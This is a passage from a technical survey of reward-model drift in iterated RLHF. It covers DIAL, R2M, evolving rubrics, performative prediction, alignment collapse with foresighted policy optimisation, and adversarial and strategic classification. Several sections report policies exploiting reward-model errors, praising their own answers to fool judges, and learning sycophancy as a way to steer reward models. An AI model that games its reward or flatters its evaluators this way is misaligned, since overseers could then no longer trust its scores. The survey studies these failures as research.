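The policy already generates thousands of new outputs during training, so only the labels are expensive. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) proposes a method called DIAL that uses labelled comparisons from one domain and unlabelled text from another. A language model turns each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A small network, the critic, learns to tell the two domains apart from the embeddings, while the language model learns to make them indistinguishable. A second network learns to predict the labelled preferences from the same embeddings.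 Ideally, this second network can then rely only on features that mean the same thing in both domains.

They prove that the reward model's error in the new domain is at most

(error in the old domain) + (K/2) × W

W is the Wasserstein distance between the domains, roughly the least "moving" needed to turn one distribution into the other. K limits how quickly the score can change with the input. Training reduces both terms, using labels only for the first.

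DIAL worked well when the two domains differed mainly in surface form. On noisy Reddit posts, a reward model trained on cleaned-up text ranked 67.1% of pairs correctly. DIAL raised this to 70.3%, closing more than half of the gap to a reward model trained on labelled noisy posts. It helped much less when the task changed from scoring short fragments of arguments to scoring whole student essays. The rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.508 to 0.556, whereas training on labelled essays gave 0.855.

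Wu and Choudhury didn't test a policy that changes during training, and that case may be harder. Training is meant to improve the policy, so its later outputs should differ in quality from its earlier ones. A method that makes early and late outputs look alike to the reward model could erase the difference it needs to score. If late summaries were full of a flattering phrase that no early summary contained, DIAL would train the reward model to ignore the phrase, so the model would neither reward nor penalise it.

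### Reading the policy's internal states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that gives the reward model information about the policy. For each response, R2M passes the policy's last-layer hidden states, which are lists of numbers that layer produces as it processes text, into the reward model. It gradually gives them more weight during training. After every policy update, R2M retrains only the small components that read the hidden states and produce the score, which keeps the extra computing low.

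R2M uses no new labels. For each prompt, it trains the reward model to prefer the policy's highest-scoring response over its lowest-scoring one. An additional term widens the gaps between scores. So if the reward model overrates a response enough to rank it highest, the update raises that response's score further.

The policies nevertheless improved. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison of chatbot answers, from 30.2% to 38.2%. With a smaller policy, the win rate on Reddit summaries rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise cut the AlpacaEval win rate to 26.4%, so the hidden states seem to contain useful information.

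The same paper shows the risk of training a model on its own scores. When the researchers retrained only the final scoring component on self-labelled pairs, without the hidden states, the AlpacaEval win rate hardly changed (31.8%), but the win rate on summaries fell from 75.3% to 66.9%.

Huang and colleagues also report that the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and to 78.6% with another. They measured this on UltraFeedback, a public dataset. Razin and colleagues found that the reward model that scored best on this dataset did worst on the policy's own outputs. The accuracy figures therefore don't establish that R2M improves on-policy accuracy, and the policies' win rates are better evidence for R2M.

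### Scoring directly with a general model

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) noted that a trained reward model goes "stale" as the policy changes, and proposed replacing it with a general language model that rates each new output from 1 to 10. The score is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each. For example, probabilities of 0.5 for 7, 0.3 for 8 and 0.2 for 9 give a score of 7.7 before rescaling.

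On Reddit summaries, human judges preferred the policy trained this way 60% of the time over one trained with a reward model that had learned from the same general model's labels. Staleness may explain only part of this result, because training a reward model to imitate the general model's labels also loses information.

Direct scoring has since become common, and several of the judges described earlier work this way. A general model hasn't been fitted to one policy's outputs, so there is no narrow training set for the policy to drift away from. But the model is still frozen, and a policy can exploit its errors, as in the collapsed run that Zhao and colleagues described. Lee and colleagues also estimated that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human ones, which makes regular retraining more affordable but replaces people's judgement with the model's.

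### Rewriting the criteria during training

A judge usually needs to know what to look for. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and the judge decides which of them a response meets. The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, the prompt is how to test for carbon dioxide, and a response earns nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility still scores 9/9. If someone adds a criterion worth −3 for irrelevant detail, the same answer scores 6/9.

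Criteria written before training can't cover everything a policy will learn to do. Rezaei and colleagues cite policies that learned to praise their own answers as relevant, which often convinced the judge. Criteria also stop being useful once every response meets all of them, because all responses then get the same reward.

OnlineRubrics starts with criteria written by people. At each step, a language model compares responses from the current policy with responses from an earlier one and turns the differences into new criteria, about eight per prompt. These apply alongside the human ones. A short proof in the paper shows that the error in each policy update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. The proof assumes that every criterion in the rubric is valid, so adding a bad one could make the update worse.

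In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a rubric writer alongside the policy and update both at every step. They reward the writer for criteria that distinguish between the policy's responses, cover different qualities, resemble a set of reference criteria and help the policy revise its answers.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, found that updating on a fixed schedule wasted much of the training. When they alternated between training the policy and training the rubrics, 27% to 32% of prompts gave no signal for most of the run because all eight responses got the same score, and the share had reached 44% by step 1,000. Their method, RACE, checks whether such responses really are alike. If they differ, it treats the rubric as the cause and saves the case for training the rubric writer. It switches to that training when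 too many prompts have uniformly high scores, and returns to the policy when the rubrics stop improving. With RACE, the share of prompts without a signal stayed between 22% and 25% in later training.

*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper with a nearly identical name, uses one model to write both the responses and the criteria. The method rewards criteria that distinguish between responses, and sets of criteria that agree with one another about which responses are better. A frozen copy of the starting model removes criteria that are false, redundant or unsupported.

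All four methods did better than fixed criteria on their main measures.

| Study | Measure | Fixed criteria | Changing criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | AlpacaEval win rate | 46.4% | 55.0% |
| Rezaei and colleagues | The same, adjusted for length | 28.0% | 30.4% |
| Ding and colleagues | Share of points on hard medical questions | 27.8% | 36.6% |
| Guan and colleagues | Average of five benchmarks | 52.9 | 56.3 |
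| Chen and colleagues | Average of eight benchmarks | 71.1 | 73.0 |

The rows aren't comparable because each study used different models, tests and fixed criteria. The first two rows give reason for caution about the size of the gains. Before training, the policy's win rate was 30.0%, or 28.2% after adjusting for length, so fixed human criteria raised the raw rate by 16 points but did not raise the adjusted rate. Changing criteria brought a real improvement, but most of the apparent gain over fixed criteria disappears after adjusting for length.

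Guan and colleagues have the strongest design, with three seeds per method and a final evaluator from a different model family than the judge used in training. Their results also suggest that rewriting criteria isn't enough by itself. The improvement came when the model writing the rubric was also being trained. When an untrained model of the same size rewrote the criteria, the average was 53.2, hardly better than with fixed criteria.

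None of the four studies tracked the reward model's accuracy on the current policy's outputs against human labels during training. They show that the final policies did better on benchmarks, which is indirect evidence that the scores stayed accurate.

### What keeps a changing scorer honest?

A rubric writer that earns reward for separating responses can use any feature that varies between them. "Mentions a number in the first sentence" might split a set of summaries perfectly, although no reader cares about it. Something outside the training loop has to tie the criteria to what people want.

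Ding and colleagues tested training without such an anchor. In one version, they removed the reference criteria and rewarded the rubric writer when an answer scored higher on the writer's rubric after being revised to fit it. A rubric that is easy to satisfy would earn a high reward. The table gives the results for a 4-billion-parameter policy.

| Training | Hard medical questions | Other medical questions | General chat (out of 10) | Following instructions |
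|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 56.0% | 7.82 | 47.8% |
| Fixed reference criteria | 27.8% | 42.2% | 6.04 | 32.5% |
| Changing, with reference criteria | 36.6% | 60.5% | 7.74 | 53.9% |
| Changing, without reference criteria | 34.0% | 41.7% | 6.55 | 34.5% |

The version without an anchor kept most of the gain on questions like those in training, but fell below the untrained policy on everything else. A developer who looked only at the first column would have missed the drop. The fixed reference criteria failed in the same way, so having an anchor isn't enough. Each result comes from a single run, and the same judge scored training and most of the evaluation, which may inflate the scores of all three trained policies.

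Guan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed the frozen copy that checks criteria. Human annotators then judged 39% of the final criteria invalid, compared with 5% with the check in place. The score on one medical benchmark fell only from 45.1 to 43.1, but on another it fell from 53.8 to 47.8, below the untrained model's 49.3.

In RACE, the judge that applies the rubrics is frozen, but the examples for training the rubric writer come from its own past verdicts. The response that the old rubric scored higher is treated as better, and a new rubric loses reward if it reverses the order. The writer can therefore learn to separate two responses more clearly, but it can't learn that the old rubric ranked them in the wrong order. When all the scores are tied, an arbitrary rule decides which response is treated as better. The damage seems limited in practice, because the trained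 rubrics also beat those from fixed-schedule training, by 49.2% to 46.0%, on RewardBench 2, a public test with its own labels.

A frozen anchor can also be exploited, like the reward model it is meant to keep accurate. Guan and colleagues reward their rubric writer for criteria that pass the frozen check, so a long enough run could teach it to write criteria that only look valid to the starting model. They keep a set of base criteria fixed, but the changing criteria carry equal weight in the reward, so a response can make up for failing the fixed ones by meeting the changing ones. In the main runs, a model wrote the base criteria too. Human comparisons of current outputs don't have this weakness, but most of the cheaper methods leave them out.

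## When does repeated retraining settle, and when does it reinforce its own errors?

Each retrained reward model changes the policy, which then produces the outputs for the next round of comparisons. Whether this loop settles depends largely on how strongly a change in the reward model's scores changes those outputs. The loop can settle even while the reward model still has errors that new comparisons don't reveal.

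### Predictions that change their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) developed a general theory of such loops in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast invalidates it. In 1954, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast.

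The theory's central concept is the distribution map, which maps a model's parameters θ to D(θ), the distribution of the data that appears once developers deploy that model. In RLHF, the model is the reward model, and D(θ) is the distribution of comparisons between outputs of the policy trained against it.

The basic theory assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data both times. That is roughly true of RLHF if developers restart the policy from the same checkpoint in every round. If they continue from the latest policy, its outputs also depend on all the earlier reward models.

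### Stable and optimal points

Write ℓ(z; θ) for the loss, meaning the penalty for model θ's prediction on data point z. The theory distinguishes two kinds of solution:

- A stable point θ_S has the lowest average loss of any model on data from D(θ_S). Retraining on that data returns the same model.
- An optimal point θ_O has the lowest average loss when each model faces the data that its own deployment would produce.

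An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows how they differ. Half of a bank's applicants are high-risk and half are low-risk. The bank predicts a default probability of 0.5 + θ for high-risk applicants and 0.5 − θ for low-risk applicants. Because the predictions affect interest rates, the true probabilities are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ, respectively.

Retraining settles at θ = 0.25, where the bank predicts that 75% of high-risk applicants will default, and 75% do. But the average squared error is lower at θ = 1/3 (0.183 against 0.188), even though the bank then predicts that 83% will default and only 77% do. The exaggerated predictions push the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes the outcomes easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

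Neither a stable point nor an optimal one guarantees a good policy, because both are defined by the reward model's prediction error, while developers care about the policy's gold reward. An optimal reward model might train the policy to write only outputs that are easy to score. A stable one might underrate concise summaries so badly that the policy never writes any, so no new comparison would expose the mistake. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

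Developers can easily check stability by collecting comparisons on the current policy's outputs, fitting a new reward model to some of them, and testing whether it predicts the rest better than the current reward model does. Optimality is harder to check because developers can't see the outputs that other reward models would have led to.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

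ε < γ/β

The three symbols have these meanings:

- ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. If two models' parameters are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd in Wasserstein distance, the measure of "moving" that also appears in the DIAL bound.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters change. A loss with γ above zero is strongly convex, which means that it has a single, well-defined minimum.
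- β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point or the parameters move by a given distance.

The proof compares what happens when developers deploy two different models and retrain each:

1. If the models are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd.
2. This changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd.
3. The loss has a curvature of at least γ, so its minimum moves by at most βεd/γ.

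Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting model.

Suppose the model is a single number θ that predicts the mean of some data, and deploying it makes that mean 1 + εθ. Retraining sets θ to the latest mean. With squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. If ε is 0.5 and θ starts at 0, the sequence is 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, and it tends to 2. If ε is 1.2, the sequence is 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, and it grows without limit. A stable point still exists at −5, but retraining moves θ away from it.

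Convergence can also be slow. Four rounds remove 94% of the distance to the stable point if the factor is 0.5, but only 19% if it is 0.95. It is therefore hard to tell slow convergence from none in a four-round experiment like that of Wolf and colleagues.

In RLHF, sensitivity presumably depends on the KL penalty, because a weaker penalty lets the same change in a score shift the policy's outputs further. Weakening the penalty could therefore stop the loop from settling. But developers can't check this by comparing ε with γ/β, because the theorem requires a strongly convex loss, and the loss of a neural reward model generally isn't strongly convex.

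The theory also bears on how often to retrain. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that updating and redeploying after every data point works well when the feedback is weak, but that training converges faster with more data collected between deployments when the feedback is strong.

### Strong feedback

Retraining can settle even when the feedback is strong, according to Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. His argument requires that some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. In the one-number example, this stable signal is the 1 in 1 + εθ. Adding a penalty of δθ² to the squared error changes the update to

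next θ = (1 + εθ) / (1 + δ)

With ε = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the sequence that diverged becomes 0, 0.67, 1.2, 1.63 and converges to 3.33. When feedback is positive, any δ above ε − 1 is enough to make the sequence converge.

The size of the limit depends on the penalty, so it means little. But Hardt proves that if a model makes many predictions and the feedback is equally strong for all of them, retraining recovers the right proportions between them, and hence the right ranking. If the feedback is stronger for some predictions than for others, the ranking can be wrong too.

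In this simple model, two updates are enough to measure the feedback. The sequence 0, 1, 2.2 has steps of 1 and 1.2, and their ratio, 1.2, is ε. A developer could see from the growing steps that the loop won't settle. This doesn't work if people's preferences are also changing, because the steps then reflect both causes.

Hardt also distinguishes feedback through the inputs from feedback through the labels. If a model can fit every input separately, its best fit doesn't depend on how often each input appears, as long as none disappears. So if human verdicts don't depend on the reward model, a sufficiently flexible reward model could learn the right scores in a single round, given unlimited comparisons. Covariate shift, a change in the inputs alone, causes lasting problems only if the reward model is too limited or some kinds of output have too few comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues' argument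 that the best fit differs between successive policies relies on a similar limitation.

Feedback can also come through the labels. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) discusses language models that influence which prompts and responses enter their own training data, and so help produce their own supervision. R2M and RACE have a similar loop because they train on their own earlier verdicts, so more data of the same kind wouldn't correct their errors.

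### Mixtures of models

A stable model may not exist if a small change in the model can cause a sudden jump in the data. Suppose a model predicts a number θ, and the outcome is always 1 when θ is at most 0.5 and always 0 when θ is higher. Starting from 0, retraining on the latest data gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, so every prediction is wrong. A policy could produce a similar cycle if it abruptly switches style when one kind of output starts to score higher than another.

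In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid the problem by letting developers choose at random from several models. They call such a mixture stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. Their proof uses no-regret algorithms, which update a model after each observation so that, over time, its average loss is nearly as low as that of the best fixed model in hindsight. A mixture that gives equal weight to all the models from such a run is approximately stable. They assume nothing about how models affect the data.

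Retraining on all past data is one way to get such a mixture, provided the loss is strongly convex. In the example with the jump, this gives the sequence 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, ..., which approaches 0.5. The squared error falls from 1 to about 0.25, the lowest possible in this problem.

Pooling old data with new slows the correction of errors if earlier models produced some of the old data. Hardt considers a language model retrained on new data that is one-tenth real and nine-tenths its own output. If each batch replaces the last, the error halves in about seven rounds. If developers keep every batch, each halving takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed, because the old mistakes stay in the pool. Human comparisons of old outputs don't carry over a reward model's mistakes in this way, so they remain useful for as long as preferences stay the same.

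In a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduce the required number of deployments to roughly d × log(1/error), where d is the number of parameters. They prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when the target error is very small. They also show that if εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model.

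These results are hard to apply to RLHF. Ignoring constant factors, a reward model with 70 million trainable parameters would need about 320 million rounds to reach an error of 0.01. Both papers also require a convex loss, and the reward model's loss isn't convex. The mixture also assumes that the data respond to whichever model developers draw from it. For RLHF, this would mean keeping a separate policy for each reward model and choosing a reward model and its policy at random for each prompt. Wolf and colleagues used a different procedure with their ensembles, training one policy against the average score.

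### The policy as leader

In most of this theory, the people affected by a model respond to it. In iterated RLHF, the policy responds, and training pushes it towards high scores. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader, and the reward model, which developers fit to the policy's outputs, is the follower.

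Write ψ for the policy's parameters and φ for the reward model's. Let J(ψ, φ) be the usual training objective, the average score minus the KL penalty, and let φ*(ψ) be the best reward model for comparisons of the policy's outputs. A policy that took retraining into account would maximise J(ψ, φ*(ψ)). By the chain rule, the gradient of this objective has two parts:

∂J/∂ψ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ*/dψ)

The first part is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second part, which Gauthier and colleagues call the parameter-steering term, measures how a change in the policy would alter the next reward model and, through it, the policy's score. Standard iterated RLHF leaves out this second part.

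The second part can also be written as a bonus or deduction for each response:

effective reward = current score + effect on the average score of giving this response more weight when retraining the reward model

Suppose a flattering summary scores 8 but deserves a 5. The ordinary policy update treats the 8 as permanent. Once people label such summaries, retraining the reward model will lower their scores, so an update that accounted for this would reward the policy less for writing them. It would also add a bonus for summaries that the reward model underrates, because retraining would raise their scores.

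Gauthier and colleagues use the term *alignment collapse* for what can happen without this correction, when the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting outputs reinforces them. Accurate labels should lower an overrated score, so it isn't obvious how they could reinforce an error. The paper's informal explanation describes something closer to a lag, in which the reward model corrects one error after the policy has begun to exploit another.

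The paper's analysis of a linear reward model gives a clearer case of entrenchment. Each response is a list of numbers, and its score is a weighted sum of them. The policy gives the response with the highest score after a penalty for the response's size, and that response points in the same direction as the weights. Retraining on it can make the weights larger or smaller but can't change their direction. Gauthier and colleagues prove that, when the settings meet certain conditions, the process converges to a response past the best point in that direction. If the best response lies in another direction, the process never reaches it.

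In this example, retraining both settles and preserves an error. But the proof depends on a policy with no variety. A language model samples different responses, and some of them would give the reward model information about other directions.

The steering term isn't automatically beneficial either. It favours any response that leads the next reward model to score the policy higher, whether or not the higher score is warranted. This discourages exploitation when the labels are accurate, but it would also reward the policy for misleading the labellers if it could. Gauthier and colleagues describe sycophancy as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model towards overrating it.

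### Foresighted policy optimisation

The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds an estimate of the steering term to the score. Calculating the exact term is impractical for a large reward model, so Gauthier and colleagues use two approximations that keep only a response's effect on its own score.

The first, relaxed FPO, has a simple form when the reward model learns from direct ratings:

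corrected score = R − c × (R − G) × s

R is the reward model's score, G is the gold reward, c sets the strength of the correction, and s measures how easily retraining changes the score. With c = 0.5 and s = 1, the flattering summary's score falls from 8 to 6.5. An honest summary whose score and gold reward are both 7 keeps its score and now ranks higher.

Developers don't know G during real training, so the second version, lookahead FPO, estimates the error from the reward model's latest update. If the update lowered a response's score, the method lowers it further, on the assumption that the reward model still overrates the response. The version for pairwise comparisons applies the same idea to the difference between two scores.

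Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model. Training used 500 prompts, one per step. At each step, the policy wrote eight responses of up to 32 tokens, and training made the one with the highest score, or corrected score, more likely. A gold model then compared that response with a reference answer, and the reward model learned from the result. A separate 9-billion-parameter model judged the final policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

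| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

Scores on a general knowledge test stayed at about 49% for all three policies, so the gains didn't come at the expense of knowledge.

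The 63.2% figure is weak evidence of what developers could achieve in practice. Relaxed FPO used the gold model's judgement of all eight responses when choosing one, while standard training used it only for the response already chosen. That much extra information should improve a policy regardless of the theory behind the correction. Some of Relaxed FPO's wins may also come from caution, because it sometimes declined to answer in the paper's examples and the judge was instructed to punish confident falsehoods.

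The gold model was a frozen copy of the starting policy, and its reward rose with the probability it assigned to the text. The correction therefore pulled the policy towards text the starting model was likely to write, much as a KL penalty does. The comparisons don't include the untrained model, so they don't show whether FPO improved the policy or only limited the damage from training.

Lookahead FPO is the fairer test, because it used no extra gold judgements to choose responses. It correctly identified whether the reward model was overrating or underrating a response about 93% of the time. But its advantage over standard training was small and came from a single run, with a one-sided p-value of 0.029. A two-sided test would give about 0.057, which misses the usual threshold for significance.

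### Reconciling the experiments

In other experiments, retraining reduced exploitation. Wolf and colleagues saw overoptimisation shrink over four rounds when the policy restarted each time. Ibarz and colleagues found that exploitation persisted only when the reward model was frozen.

The theory behind alignment collapse assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex. Gauthier and colleagues checked this in a simulation with a small neural reward model and found that the loss was not strongly convex at any of the 81 points they examined. The simpler approximation of the steering term still pointed in nearly the same direction as the full one (an average cosine similarity of 0.956), so the correction may not depend heavily on the assumption. In the Llama experiment, they trained only the final layer of the reward model, which makes the loss convex but leaves the model little capacity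 to correct its errors.

The reward model's capacity mattered a great deal in the simulation, where the gold reward had a single sharp peak. When the reward model had two layers of 32 units, the policy improved at first under standard training but then failed to reach the peak. With 256 units per layer, this collapse largely disappeared. The result fits the point that changes in the inputs do lasting harm only when the reward model is too limited or has too little data.

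Keeping old data also helped. The simulated reward model normally learned from the latest 50 samples, with five new ones added each round. Increasing the window to 500 samples didn't reliably prevent collapse, but keeping all the samples brought standard training close to the peak. A reward model trained only on recent samples can lose a correction once the policy stops producing the outputs that prompted it, and the policy can then return to the same exploit. Wolf and colleagues likewise got their best results by pooling the comparisons from every round.

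Memory can't be the whole explanation, because Wolf and colleagues also saw improvement when each reward model learned only from the latest comparisons. In those runs the policy restarted from the original checkpoint each time, which undid any exploitation it had learned. Gauthier and colleagues never restarted the policy, and neither did Wolf and colleagues in the runs that overoptimised again in the second round. The reward models also differed in how much they were trained between policy updates. Wolf and colleagues trained a new one on 1,000 or more comparisons before each round of policy training, whereas the one in the Llama experiment took a single step for every four prompts. A single step is far from what the theory assumes, which is that the reward model reaches its best fit before the policy changes again.

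The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but they don't show which difference matters most. An experiment on language models could determine this by separately varying the reward model's capacity, its memory and the policy's starting point, with the same gold reward throughout. It would also show whether FPO still helps once developers have taken the simpler steps of training the whole reward model and keeping the old comparisons.

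## What is known about adversaries that adapt to a deployed detector?

Spam filters and malware detectors lose accuracy after deployment, partly because spammers and malware authors respond to them. Game theory shows when a detector can account for that response in advance. Field data on Android apps show how quickly a detector loses accuracy without updates and how much of it new labels restore. A policy in training resembles such an adversary in some ways, but its trainer has far more control over it than a spam filter's operator has over spammers.

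### Three marks of adversarial drift

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, study classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into classes such as legitimate and malicious. They give three marks that set adversarial drift apart from other concept drift:

- Only the malicious inputs change.
- The change depends on the deployed classifier, because attackers learn about it before they try to get past it.
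- Attackers aim the change at the classifier, so it matters only if it lowers the classifier's performance.

An experiment in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the first mark. A simulated spammer made a small change to each spam message, and the share of spam that a standard filter missed rose from 19% to 50%. The filter's false alarm rate did not change, because the spammer did not alter the legitimate email.

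Defenders have some influence over the drift because it depends on the filter they deploy. Two companies with different filters will face different changes in their spam, so a company can choose a filter partly for the kind of attack it is likely to provoke. Sethi and Kantardzic use this influence to make attacks easier to notice.

### A model that attackers can't probe

Suppose two features both equal 1 for legitimate inputs and 0 for malicious ones. An attacker who can test inputs against a classifier that uses both features will eventually learn to match both, even though this classifier seems harder to fool than one that uses only the first. Retraining can't help at that point, because the attacks have the same features as legitimate inputs.

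A classifier that uses only the first feature is easier to fool, but attackers can't learn about the second feature by testing it. Some attacks will then have a 1 for the first feature and a 0 for the second, and a model that uses the second feature can identify them.

Sethi and Kantardzic built a system called Predict-Detect on this idea:

1. They rank the features by how informative they are and deal them out alternately to two models.
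2. The prediction model classifies every input, so attackers can learn about it by testing it. The detection model's output never leaves the system.
3. The system tracks how often the two models disagree. If the rate moves more than three standard deviations from normal, it requests labels for the next batch of inputs.
4. If the labels confirm that accuracy has dropped, the system retrains both models on them.

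They tested it in simulations based on four datasets, including one of phishing websites and one of mouse movements by humans and bots. Each simulation had five cycles of 20,000 inputs, half of them malicious. In every cycle, the attacker studied the current classifier and then attacked it. The table averages the results over the four datasets.

| Method | Accuracy | Inputs labelled |
|---|---|---|
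| No updates | 53.4% | 0% |
| Warning based on uncertain inputs | 61.3% | 1% |
| Predict-Detect, keeping the same split of features | 92.2% | 6% |
| Predict-Detect, splitting the features again after each attack | 93.9% | 5% |
| Labels for every input | 95.8% | 100% |

The method in the second row checks for a rise in the number of inputs the classifier is unsure about. The same researchers had developed it for ordinary drift, where it worked well. Here it missed most of the attacks because the simulated attacker used only inputs that the classifier was likely to accept with confidence.

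Few inputs needed labels partly because of how the simulation was designed. It had one attack per 20,000 inputs and used 1,000 labels for each attack, which comes to 5% of inputs. If attacks came every 5,000 inputs, the same procedure would label 20%. The extra labels in the third row came from false alarms.

Splitting the features again after an attack gives slightly better accuracy, but it moves some hidden features into the prediction model, where attackers can learn about them. Sethi and Kantardzic therefore advise keeping the original split for as long as it works. The design needs data redundant enough that each half of the features works by itself. On five security datasets, the weaker half was 0.1 to 4.2 percentage points less accurate than a model with all the features. Sethi and Kantardzic did not test attackers who tamper with the labels used for retraining.

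### Spam filtering as a game

The theory of such contests begins with *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004). The paper pointed out that nearly all data-mining methods assumed that the source of the data did not react to the data miner, and it treated classification as a game instead. As Rios Insua and colleagues describe it, the defender first trains the best classifier for untampered data. The adversary then works out the most profitable changes against that classifier, and the defender trains a new one that is best against those changes. In the paper's spam experiments, the new classifier greatly outperformed one trained in the usual way.

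The calculation requires each side to know the other's costs and benefits, and the adversary to know the classifier. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. They studied how an attacker could test a classifier to learn enough to attack it, and found efficient procedures for linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature. The procedures worked on real spam data. Keeping a linear filter secret is therefore weak protection if anyone can send it messages and see which ones get through.

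Later models differ in who moves first and what the adversary wants. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) lets the defender move first, because a filter is usually already running when spammers start to adapt to it. The paper also reports an objection to models in which every gain for the adversary is an equal loss for the defender. Such models defend against the most damaging possible opponent, which may be needlessly strict because a fraudster wants money, not classification errors.

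### A cut-off that allows for gaming

An adversary can be an ordinary person as well as a criminal. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the example of a school that has noticed that pupils do better if their parents own many books. If the school uses the number of books to decide admissions, parents can fill an attic with unread books. Strategic classification is a case of the performative prediction discussed earlier, with a specific account of how people respond to the model.

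One model of this adaptation is a game in which a player called Jury publishes a classifier. A second player, Contestant, sees it and may pay to change a feature before the decision. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features, so in this game a change never alters a person's correct label.

In an example with one feature, such as the number of shelves of books, only people above 5 are qualified. The contestant's utility is −1 if rejected and +1 if accepted, so going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2. Each unit of change in the feature lowers utility by 1.

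If Jury publishes a cut-off of 5, everyone above 3 can reach it by moving up less than 2, so Jury wrongly accepts people between 3 and 5. If Jury publishes a cut-off of 7, someone at 5.5 moves up 1.5 and gets in, while someone at 4.5 stays put because moving up 2.5 is more of a burden than acceptance is worth. For someone at exactly 5, the burden equals the benefit, and the model assumes that people then don't move. Jury therefore accepts only people who started above 5, as it would if nobody could change anything.

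More generally, if each unit costs k, people can profitably move by up to 2/k, so the right cut-off is 5 + 2/k. This is 9 if k is 0.5 and 25 if k is 0.1. If change is free, everyone reaches any cut-off that Jury publishes, so no cut-off separates the qualified from the rest.

The remedy depends on a good estimate of the cost. If Jury publishes 7 but a unit costs only 0.5, everyone above 3 still gets in. If a unit costs 2, qualified people between 5 and 6 no longer reach the cut-off. Even with the right estimate, qualified people between 5 and 7 bear the cost of reaching the cut-off, although they already deserved acceptance.

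With many features, Jury's problem can be much harder. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for costs of the form

cost of moving from x to y = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x))

where one function depends only on the starting point and the other only on the destination. For costs in general, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless P equals NP. They also tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of what each change would cost a spammer. It beat a standard classifier even when the estimate was well off and spammers did only a little gaming.

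### When randomising helps

A defender can also choose among several classifiers at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) finds that the defender must do so in a game where both sides move at the same time. Against any fixed rule, the attacker would choose the most profitable attack that the rule lets through, and the defender would then want a different rule.

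The defender ranks attacks by how much they earn the attacker and flags everything above a randomly drawn threshold, with probabilities that make the attacker indifferent between attacks. For example, suppose a large attack earns 1 more than a small one and the attacker loses 4 if detected. If the defender flags the large attack 25 percentage points more often, the attacker's expected loss rises by 0.25 × 4 = 1, which cancels the extra gain.

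Randomising can also help a defender who moves first and publishes the probabilities. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2026) studies a defender who draws a new classifier for every decision. The best random mixture never does worse than the best single classifier, since the defender can always put all the probability on that one. Whether it does better depends largely on how hard the classifiers are to game.

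Suppose two classifiers check different features, and the defender picks one with equal probability. Acceptance is again worth 2, so satisfying only one classifier is worth 1 on average. The cost of satisfying both is the sum of the costs of satisfying each.

| Cost of satisfying each classifier | Response to one fixed classifier | Response to the random mixture |
|---|---|---|
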